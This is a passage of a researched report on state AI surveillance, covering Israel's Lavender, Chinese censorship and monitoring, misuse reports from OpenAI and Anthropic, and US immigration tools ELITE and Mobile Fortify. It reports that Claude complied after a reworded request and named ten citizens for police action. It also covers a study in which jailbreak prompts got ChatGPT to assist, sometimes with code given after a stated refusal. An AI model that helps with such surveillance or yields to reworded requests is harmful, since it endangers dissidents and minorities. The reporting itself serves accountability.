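The comparison leaves out transcription, which costs far more than reading. If all 4 billion words were speech, at 150 words a minute, they would fill about 444,000 hours. At OpenAI's long-standing price of $0.006 a minute, transcribing them would cost $160,000 a day. Listening would also take people longer than reading, so the same calls would occupy about 56,000 listeners.

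An intelligence agency would run models on its own machines or in a sealed part of an outside provider's cloud, so its costs would differ. The gap is wide enough that even large errors in these assumptions would not close it. If the model forwards one word in every 1,000 to analysts, 33 of them can read everything it selects, while the rest is not read by any person.

### Lavender

Lavender, the best-known Israeli system, scored people rather than messages. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 and Local Call in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. Lavender reportedly learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photographs, phone data and social connections, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many of these characteristics they shared (Meyer,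 2024, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*).

The list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, treats this figure as a minimum for the first six weeks. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), officers set the score above which the army could mark a person as a target.

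Human Rights Watch also found a presentation from February 2023 in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. It thinks this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, needs examples of one kind only. The army supplies people it believes to be militants, leaves everyone else unlabelled, and trains a program to tell the two groups apart. Unlabelled people whom the program keeps confusing with the militants become new suspects. In symbols, for a person with characteristics *x*,

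P(already on the army's list | *x*) = *c* × P(militant | *x*),

where *c* is the share of militants the army already knows. Since *c* is constant, ranking people by the left side, which the program can learn, also ranks them by the right side.

This holds only if the known militants are a random sample of all militants and the list contains nobody else. Neither condition is likely in a war. The training data reportedly included some civil defence workers, so the program would have learned to treat their habits as signs of militancy. Sariel wrote in a 2021 book that frequent changes of phone or address could raise suspicion about a person. But after October 2023, bombing and evacuation orders forced much of Gaza's population to move.

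Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10%. This must mean 10% of the people flagged, because wrongly flagging 10% of Gaza's inhabitants would have produced a list of more than 200,000 names, and Lavender's list had 37,000. The rate implies that the list included about 3,700 people whom the army itself would have considered mistakes. It does not measure how many militants the system missed.

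Human review could have caught some of the misidentified targets. But Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an excerpt from the article, quotes a source who said officers spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. That check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but it couldn't show whether a man had been misidentified. At that pace, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

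Officers then reportedly had many of the targets bombed at home, either at night or when phone tracking showed they were there, and accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 bystanders to kill a junior militant. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool that sends an alert when a marked person enters a particular place, but it did not confirm the other details.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said its directives require analysts to check each target independently. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

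The 2023 presentation makes the broad denial about prediction hard to accept, but it does not prove how the army used Lavender in the war. The two accounts of human review conflict less than they seem to, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

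### Microsoft's review and withdrawal

Microsoft had at first said that it had no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It announced this in May 2025, after an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. Fortune described the statement as apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of how deeply it was involved in the war. Microsoft also conceded that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers, or in the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies run.

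The Guardian's article of 6 August led to a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. Its investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents, but not the army's files, because the company's privacy commitments to customers forbid it. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the ministry.

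Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Cloud companies that do not read their customers' data depend on leaks to enforce their bans on mass surveillance.

The decision probably did not end the surveillance. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI translation. Covington's final findings were the same as in September. Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns.

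The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reports that Microsoft shareholders voted down a proposal in December 2025 to assess how well the company's human rights checks work. In May 2026, the American digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings in full, shortly before reports that the company had dismissed the head of its Israeli business.

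In December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate another service, Al Munasseq, the app Palestinians use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. They alleged that Microsoft's Dutch servers support the app, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. Amnesty International's technical staff had reviewed the internal records behind the complaint.

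### What is known about Britain's agencies

Outsiders know much less about how other countries' agencies use language models. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, tried to find out for Britain. It concluded that British agencies appear to use AI to make sense of very large amounts of public and private data, and that their tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movements, and identify intelligence targets.

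The group chose cautious wording because it had to piece its account together from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. Some of the facts are firm, but they don't show what the software does with an intercepted message. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find key information in large amounts of data. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon would host data for Britain's agencies, and in July 2025 the government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years, some of which may go to AI.

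Privacy International's finding about the law is stronger because anyone can read the statutes. When British governments regulate AI, they exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules, and the group suspects that most other countries do the same. The agencies keep secret which models they run on intercepted communications, how often those models are wrong, and whether anyone reads the original message before acting on a summary.

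## Language models that monitor online speech in China

Chinese agencies are at least as secretive about their language models as British ones, but some of their staff and contractors have used American chatbots, whose owners can read what users type. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned these users and published accounts of what they had asked for. Much of the public evidence about how Chinese officials use language models to monitor online speech comes from those accounts and a leaked database.

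### From banned words to meaning

Chinese platforms have long relied on keyword filters, which block any message that contains a word on a forbidden list. Some entries combine words, such as a leader's name and "resign", and block only messages that contain both. Filters are fast and cheap to run, but they match characters rather than meaning, so they delete loyal posts that quote a forbidden slogan and let through hostile posts that avoid it. Internet users therefore wrote "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, and "river crab" for censorship, because the Chinese for "river crab" sounds like the official term "harmony". Each substitute worked until a censor added it to the list.

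Human reviewers caught some of the rest, but by 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, who wrote far more than people could review. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how WeChat, Weibo and other large platforms adopted AI tools in response. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, gives an example from September 2025, when microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user joked about "immortality" in a message to a colleague. The message appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. The incident is weak evidence that WeChat used AI, because an updated word list would have had the same effect.

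A language model takes the whole message into account. A program gives the model each post, along with written instructions that describe the sensitive categories and tell it to assign a category and a risk score. The program then sorts the posts by score and uses a second instruction to have the model write a briefing for officials on the highest-ranked ones. A model that accepts images would probably catch a post that says "Thank you, leaders, for our new swimming pool" under a photograph of a flooded street, which no word list would catch. The model may also infer what an unfamiliar code word means from the rest of the sentence. Once a censor has noticed the word, they can add it to the instructions in one line, whereas an older classifier would need new labelled examples.

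False alerts cause fewer problems for a censor than for a police force. If a platform wrongly deletes a harmless post, the author may be annoyed, but no officer has to check the alert. The platform can therefore set a low threshold for deletion. False alerts create more work when officials want to question the people who wrote the posts.

Law argues that censorship also deprives these systems of examples. People who fear punishment write less about politics or use coded language, so there is less dissent for a model to learn from. Posts from X or Facebook only partly make up for this, because people inside China express themselves differently. Law advises Chinese critics on Western platforms to write plainly, so they don't give censors more examples of coded speech.

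The shortage matters most for classifiers trained on labelled posts. Large language models have already been trained on a great deal of political writing, and a censor can tell them what else to look for. Someone still has to notice a new form of protest first. In 2022, for example, demonstrators against COVID restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, so there was no slogan to search for. Platforms still leave ambiguous cases to human reviewers, and Law considers it unclear whether AI has made the censorship system as a whole much cheaper.

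### The leaked database

A security researcher known as NetAskari found evidence of such a system on an unsecured server at Baidu, the Chinese search company. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) describes a database of 133,000 pieces of sensitive content, with entries up to December 2024. The entries included a complaint about rural poverty, a news report about a corrupt Communist Party member, and a plea for help against police officers extorting business owners. People can write about all of these without using a forbidden word.

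The database also contained instructions for a language model to classify and rank the material. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), there were 38 categories, from "culture" and "sports" to politically controversial subjects, and the main purpose seemed to be sorting content related to public opinion. The 133,000 items may have been training examples, or they may have been posts the system was already sorting. The written instructions fit the second explanation slightly better, since a model that follows instructions does not need retraining for each task.

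Nobody has established who built the system. Baidu rents server space to customers, so the data's presence on a Baidu server is weak evidence of who owns it. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the data and told TechCrunch that it was "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for this work. The data is good evidence of that intention, but it does not show how often the model was right or whether any platform deleted posts because of its output.

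### The tools that OpenAI's users were selling

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts whose users were working on the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) reports that the users used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the tool and correct its code. According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls for demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

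OpenAI could not verify any of these claims, and the users had a reason to exaggerate because they were writing a sales pitch. The evidence for a Chinese origin is stronger. The users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland office hours, and had ChatGPT translate screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. The tool did not run on OpenAI's models, so the company could not see whether anyone had used it. OpenAI's rules prohibit unauthorised monitoring of individuals, including on behalf of governments that seek to suppress personal freedoms, according to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025).

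OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for project plans and publicity for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The tool would scan six platforms, including X, YouTube and TikTok, for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Xinjiang's policing platform already made such comparisons without a language model, so ChatGPT probably helped only with writing the proposal.

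OpenAI described the second user as likely connected to a government entity and could not confirm that any agency had used either tool. Its June 2026 report attributed the travel proposal to "Chinese government entities" without the "likely", so the original wording is safer to rely on.

Other users asked ChatGPT to investigate people directly. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

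OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another case, in which users asked ChatGPT to design a complete monitoring system. The system would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it. The users' vocabulary and their requests for risk assessments of protests, petitions and crowds in Shanghai suggested a connection with the police, but OpenAI could not establish which organisation they belonged to.

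### Monitoring carried out with Claude

Most of OpenAI's cases concern plans for monitoring tools, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people who used Claude itself to monitor online speech.

The clearest example comes from what Anthropic believes was a city's cyber police unit. The unit used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to extract posts from web pages, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The accounts it monitored included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage and censored news from China on X.

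A police academy student with links to the unit asked Claude to process a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the student tried again with different instructions, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them by whether the police should stop them from petitioning the authorities, summon them for questioning, or monitor their movements and messages. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten people.

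A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It also asked for the meeting point, route and finish of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. The bureau then wrote a manual on the method for its staff, including an instruction telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual is stronger evidence of routine use than a single conversation would be, because an office that writes one presumably expects to keep using the method.

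Another group of accounts compiled files on religious figures and organisations, including Catholic cardinals in Asia, the leadership of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The files recorded birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, and had a section for each person's *zhuashou* ("grab handle"), something officials could use as leverage. Anthropic reports that a single office with an AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had previously taken many teams of analysts. The company considers the operation aligned with the Chinese government, partly because one user claimed to be an information security officer for the state.

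A fifth operation used Claude to turn foreign news and social media into briefings for officials. Claude scored each item by political sensitivity and rewrote it in approved language, changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting quotation marks around "human rights violations". Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor did this for government clients. The system handled between 15 and just over 30 articles a day, which one person could easily read, so Claude mostly saved the work of scoring, rewriting and formatting them.

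In the last Chinese case, the operator moved from monitoring to espionage. The operator collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to track Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. Claude turned the conversations into profiles that noted debts, separated families and loss of faith in the cause. The operator, who did not know Arabic, then used Claude to write to possible informants in Syrian dialect and offer them money. Claude refused several requests, including for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic calls the operation government-aligned but has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than part of it.

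Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked unevenly. In one of the police and state security cases, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the full conversations. Both companies also have an interest in how readers see these cases. OpenAI presents its bans as a defence of "democratic AI", and in the report that describes its cases, Anthropic also accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models.

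### How readily ChatGPT helps

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), a study from Simon Fraser University in Canada, tested how often ChatGPT agrees to requests for help with surveillance. It used 110 requests in seven categories. Half were direct and half were jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, for instance by presenting the task as fiction or authorised research.

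The researchers sent each request to the free ChatGPT website in a new session without logging in, so ChatGPT had no earlier conversation to draw on. If ChatGPT did not give real help with a direct request, they tried once more, adding a standard jailbreak text before the request. One person read every answer and judged whether it contained substantive help.

| Category | Requests | Answered with substantive help |
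|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several methods | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Infrastructure, such as camera networks | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Inferring private traits, such as health or beliefs | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Code for surveillance tools | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 (44%) |

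ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 direct requests on the first attempt and eight more on the second. It helped with 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, and 35 of those 40 answers neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a lawful alternative. In three other cases, ChatGPT said it would not help but then supplied code for a narrower version of the task. Software that only looks for the wording of a refusal would count these responses as safe.

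ChatGPT apparently treated much of this as ordinary engineering. A request for a camera network may well be ordinary, because an airport could make the same request, but other requests mentioned political dissidents or covert microphones. The category that includes censorship had the most refusals, perhaps because the purpose of those requests is easier to recognise.

The overall figure of 73 out of 110 is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would help in general, because the researchers developed their requests by trial and error against the same chatbot, and a different set would have given a different rate. The study also cannot show how much jailbreaks help, because the requests in its two halves were for different things. With only 55 requests in each half, the difference between 33 and 40 could easily be due to chance.

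The study covers one product between March and May 2026, and the website does not show which version of the model answered. Only one person judged the answers, although two language models given the same task agreed with that person 85% to 96% of the time. Hussain did not compare the answers with web search results. The study suggests that a skilled engineer would gain less from ChatGPT than a state with few engineers, which is plausible but untested.

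### What the companies cannot see

A refusal matters less to a user who has another model. The developers of an open-weight model publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Once someone has downloaded the model, the developers do not see their requests and cannot ban them from using it. The code in the "Peer Review" case most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, but compressed versions need about five and fit on a good laptop. Sorting posts into categories and summarising them does not require the best available model.

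The most informative evidence about Chinese models comes from someone who used ChatGPT to edit reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links this user to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

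Other reports by this user described police running models on their own machines for monitoring, profiling and translation. In one, the user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in pictures. According to another, 300 people in the province worked on online influence.

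OpenAI could not confirm which models the police used, but it could check some of the user's other claims. The reports described a false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Such material did spread online in August 2023. This makes the user a fairly credible witness, but "experimented with" may mean anything from a week's trial to daily use.

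The companies' reports contain little about the market for language models. The operator in the Syrian case also drafted bids and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at government bureaus. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a private Chinese technology company that probably ran social media campaigns for provincial governments. Agencies evidently buy such services from contractors, but the reports do not show which models the contractors deliver or how well those models work. Procurement records would show more, as they did for Xinjiang's platform.

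Anthropic accused two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the forwarded material included surveillance footage of a tracked individual, from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That user presumably thought the footage was going to a Chinese company.

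The banned accounts are therefore a poor sample of what Chinese agencies do. They exclude everyone who used only domestic models, and probably overrepresent people who were careless or whose offices had no better tools. OpenAI described its cases as a "limited snapshot", consistent with individuals using ChatGPT rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The number of bans cannot show whether such monitoring is growing, because it also depends on how hard the companies look for these accounts.

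Anthropic found other states doing similar work. Two Iranian units used Claude to build surveillance tools and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which they picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A company that Anthropic identified as S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor, used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political leaning. In Mali, a consultant to the state intelligence service had Claude write most of the software for a system to intercept calls and messages on all three national mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system uses a language model on the service's own machines to compile files on people, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant did not affect it.

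## Face scans and address scoring in US immigration enforcement

A federal judge made officers from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, describe their software under oath. In December 2025, they told a court in Oregon about two apps. ELITE maps where people with immigration records probably live, and Mobile Fortify uses a photograph of a person's face to search for their identity. Mobile Fortify was developed by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which, like ICE, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

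### From scattered addresses to a map

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police. The technology news site 404 Media made the tool public in January 2026 in *‘ELITE’*, an article based on a leaked user guide, contract records and a court transcript the site had bought. The guide does not name the developer, but the tool's full name appears in an addendum to a Palantir contract with ICE. The addendum was worth $29.9 million and ran for at least a year from September 2025.

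The guide lists three sources of addresses. Two are the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees public health insurance, and the agency that handles applications for residence and citizenship. The third, "CLEAR", is probably the product of that name from Thomson Reuters, which acts here as a data broker, a company that sells personal data. ELITE may have other sources, since the guide mentions "integrating new data sources".

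Some addresses come from documents rather than databases. ELITE uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Software then has to standardise the addresses, so that "12 Oak St, Apt 3" and "12 Oak Street #3" count as the same place.

ELITE then links each address to a person. Officers can look people up by name, date of birth or Alien Number, which the government gives to each immigrant. Immigration files include that number, but health records and brokers' files usually don't. The software presumably matches those records by name and date of birth, which can combine two people's records into one. No public document explains how ELITE avoids this.

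The officer sees each person's photograph, identifying details and address, along with the source of the address and an "address confidence score" out of 100. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The guide gives 98.95 and 77.25 as examples, but the decimals don't show that the scores are precise. If 77.25 were a true probability, officers using addresses with that score would go to the wrong home about 23 times in 100. ICE also pays private investigators and bounty hunters to verify addresses, and could use their results to check whether the scores are accurate.

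Officers can filter the map by criminal record, location or "Special Operations", which are groups of people ICE's leadership has chosen to target. They can then select people one by one or draw a shape around an area to see everyone in it. Supervisors approve the selections before officers go out.

A deportation officer identified as JB told the court why the map matters. Officers go to "a more dense population", he said, and not to a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lives there. His reasoning amounts to adding up probabilities. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances that each person on the map still lives at the listed address, the number whom officers can expect to find in an area is

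*N* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …

JB's single pin adds 0.1 to the number of people a team can expect to find. An apartment block with 40 pins at 50% each adds 20, so a team that needs arrests will go to the block.

But ICE can deport only some of those 20 people. Officers testified that the map shows people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past dealings with immigration authorities, so it can include immigrants who have since become citizens. If a quarter of the people on the map were deportable, five of the 20 in the block would be. Density on the map shows where immigrants live, whether or not they are in the country lawfully.

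### How Homeland Security describes the same tool

DHS must publish an inventory of its AI systems. The January 2026 edition describes ELITE much more narrowly than the guide or the officers did.

| | Leaked user guide | Officers' testimony | DHS inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | A map, personal files and address scores | How many people are in an area, and how likely they are to be there | "Normalized address data" |
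| What it is for | Finding and ranking "high-value targets" | Choosing where to go | Building "usable enforcement leads" |
| How reliable it is | Officers must confirm that each person is deportable | Leads are generally "not accurate" | People check and validate the output |

The narrow description affects which safeguards apply to ELITE. A White House memo on AI requires agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS decided that ELITE does not meet this definition. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 49 systems that the department had presumed to be high-impact and then exempted in this way.

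DHS's description of ELITE in its inventory may be literally correct if the department counts only the language model that extracts addresses as AI and treats the map and personal files as ordinary software, but it would still mislead readers about the whole tool. Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), conclude that the inventory significantly understates what ELITE does.

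It is harder to settle whether ELITE is a "principal basis" for arrests. JB's evidence suggests that it helped determine where officers went, but that they used other methods to choose whom to stop there. DHS could therefore argue that no arrest rested mainly on ELITE. But the choice of place determined who was at risk of being stopped. The memo's definition seems to fit decisions about individuals better than those about neighbourhoods.

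### One face against 1.2 billion images

An agent using Mobile Fortify photographs someone with a phone, and the app runs a one-to-many search, as the cameras in London do. Federal records show that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). That is about 70,000 times the size of a London watchlist of 17,000 people.

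Any match for someone the government has never photographed is false, and searching a collection this large can produce one even when the error rate is tiny. If each comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a search of the whole collection would produce at least one about 70% of the time. The real chance could be much lower, because the app may search only part of the collection and many images show the same people.

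Hendrix notes that ICE has described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. But a result is correct only if the app finds the right person and that person's record is up to date. A correct match to an old file could still show a new citizen as deportable.

People cannot refuse a scan, and ICE keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years, according to the online encyclopedia article *Mobile Fortify*. London's police, by contrast, delete a passer-by's biometric data immediately if there is no match.

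Agents also used the app in Minnesota during Operation Metro Surge, a campaign in early 2026 that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the technology harms some racial groups more than others. The operation focused partly on the area's Somali community, most of whom are US citizens. In the US government's 2019 tests, many algorithms had some of their highest false match rates on East African faces. Test results for the app's own algorithm would show whether it has the same weakness.

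### The van in Woodburn

The clearest account of the two apps in use comes from *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, a case named after a 45-year-old farmworker's initials. On 30 October 2025, ICE officers in three unmarked vehicles were watching an apartment complex in Woodburn, a farming town south of Portland. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts what happened next, based on the judge's opinion and the testimony.

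One officer had called the site "target rich" in a group chat, meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Officers read out number plates at random to a colleague, who checked them against a database. When a man got into a white van, they ran its plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving it.

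M-J-M-A- was on her way to work in a van when officers broke a window, pulled her out and photographed her. The face recognition app Mobile Fortify returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else, so at least one of the two names was wrong. Her lawyers say both were.

Officers had already taken her out of the van when they scanned her face, so the scan did not cause the stop. The earlier mistake was to treat the license plate as proof of who was inside, when it identifies only the vehicle's owner. The scan could have corrected this, but its result was uncertain and the officers detained her anyway. The judge noted that nothing short of fingerprinting would have made her identity certain. According to the DHS inventory, Mobile Fortify can compare fingerprints as well as faces.

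ICE detained more than 30 other people that day. It took M-J-M-A- to a detention centre in Tacoma, in neighbouring Washington state, and released her within days, after her lawyers went to court.

According to IBTimes UK, JB also testified that his team of nine to twelve officers had a verbal instruction to make eight arrests a day, and that he had met the target. DHS has consistently denied having formal quotas. An unwritten instruction to one team is compatible with that denial, but it would have the same effect on the officers as a formal quota, giving them a reason to accept "similar person" as good enough.

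### The ruling on the arrests

US immigration officers may arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officers can get a warrant. The warrant is not hard to get, since an ICE supervisor can sign it.

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found evidence that officers in Oregon routinely failed to consider whether people were likely to escape before arresting them without a warrant. He wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find farmworkers, and he rejected their later suggestion that the van might have been involved in smuggling as an unfounded pretext. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the preliminary injunction he issued in February 2026 requires officers in Oregon to have probable cause to believe that a particular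 person is likely to escape before making a warrantless arrest. It also requires ICE to report every 30 days on its arrests and the reasons for them.

The injunction restricts arrests, but both apps remain legal to use in Oregon. Even a perfect face match would not have justified the arrest of M-J-M-A-, because a match cannot show whether someone is likely to flee. ELITE may even weaken ICE's position, because if the agency is 99% confident that it knows where a person lives, it will find it harder to argue that it had no time to get a supervisor's signature.

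ICE maintained that the arrests were individual cases rather than a policy, according to Courthouse News. Its lawyers also relied on a January 2026 memo from its acting director, Todd Lyons, which told agents to assess and record the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what agents were doing on the street. Judges in Colorado and Washington, D.C., had already imposed similar limits (Maldonado, 2026, *Federal judge blocks immigration agents from making warrantless arrests in Oregon*).

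The government has appealed the injunction and the decision to let the plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. The injunction remains in force during the appeal, but on 2 November 2026 the judge ruled that ICE had "consistently failed to follow" it, according to the court record in Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. OPB's *'This is sloppy work'* (2026) reports that he also found that an officer had lied in an arrest report, and that he questioned the truthfulness of all ICE arrest reports in Oregon. The finding that an officer lied is probably more damaging to the remedy, which depends on officers honestly recording why they arrested someone.

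### Contracts, agreements and plans

Officers confirmed under oath that ELITE and Mobile Fortify are in use. For other tools and data, the only public evidence is often a signed contract or a plan.

| Tool or data | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| ImmigrationOS | Contract from April 2025, with a prototype due that September |
| Clearview AI | Contract from September 2025 |
| Medicaid records | Signed agreement giving ICE access |
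| Voter records | Documented bulk analysis, and a plan to move the data into ELITE |
| Face recognition app for local police | ICE plan covering possibly more than 1,000 agencies |

ImmigrationOS is a $30 million upgrade to the case management system that Palantir has run for ICE since 2014. Feng and Stanley report that the contract describes three functions: choosing whom to deport first, tracking people who leave voluntarily or overstay a visa, and managing each deportation from start to finish. The contract, which runs until September 2027, shows what ICE wanted to buy but is weak evidence of what Palantir has delivered.

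The connection between ImmigrationOS and ELITE is also unclear. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) note in *From Records to Raids* that the two systems' functions overlap substantially. ICE bought ImmigrationOS without inviting competing bids, arguing that the need was urgent and only Palantir could meet it, but ICE's long dependence on Palantir is part of the reason no other company could.

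Clearview AI sells searches of a database of faces that it collected from websites and social media, so it can identify people who have never given a government their photograph. Hendrix reports that DHS awarded the company a $3.8 million contract, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates ICE's contract to 9 September 2025. Such a contract does not show whose faces agents have searched for.

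Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, holds the records of about 80 million patients. In 2025 its administrators signed an agreement giving ICE access to personal data from those records. This is probably one way addresses from the health department reach ELITE, but the user guide names only the department, not Medicaid, and the department also keeps records on refugees and on children who arrive without their parents.

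Using such records for enforcement can also make them less reliable. According to Hendrix, Georgetown University researchers found that ICE's surveillance deters people from enrolling in healthcare, reporting crimes or connecting their homes to utilities. People who avoid these services do not provide new addresses, so ELITE's scores would have to rely on older data.

The newest source is voter data. ICE records show that the agency analysed voter data in bulk and planned to move an expanded version into ELITE (Kimery, 2026, *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*). Only citizens may vote in federal elections, so almost everyone on a voter roll is a citizen, whom ICE cannot deport. If ICE is looking for the few non-citizens who have registered, most of the apparent matches could be citizens whose immigration files are out of date.

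*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes a planned app that would let local police verify a person's immigration status from their face. CBP had already released a face recognition app for state and local police in November 2025. The ICE plan would let many more officers scan faces, and local officers meet far more people than immigration agents do, mostly for reasons unrelated to immigration.

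### Protesters and observers

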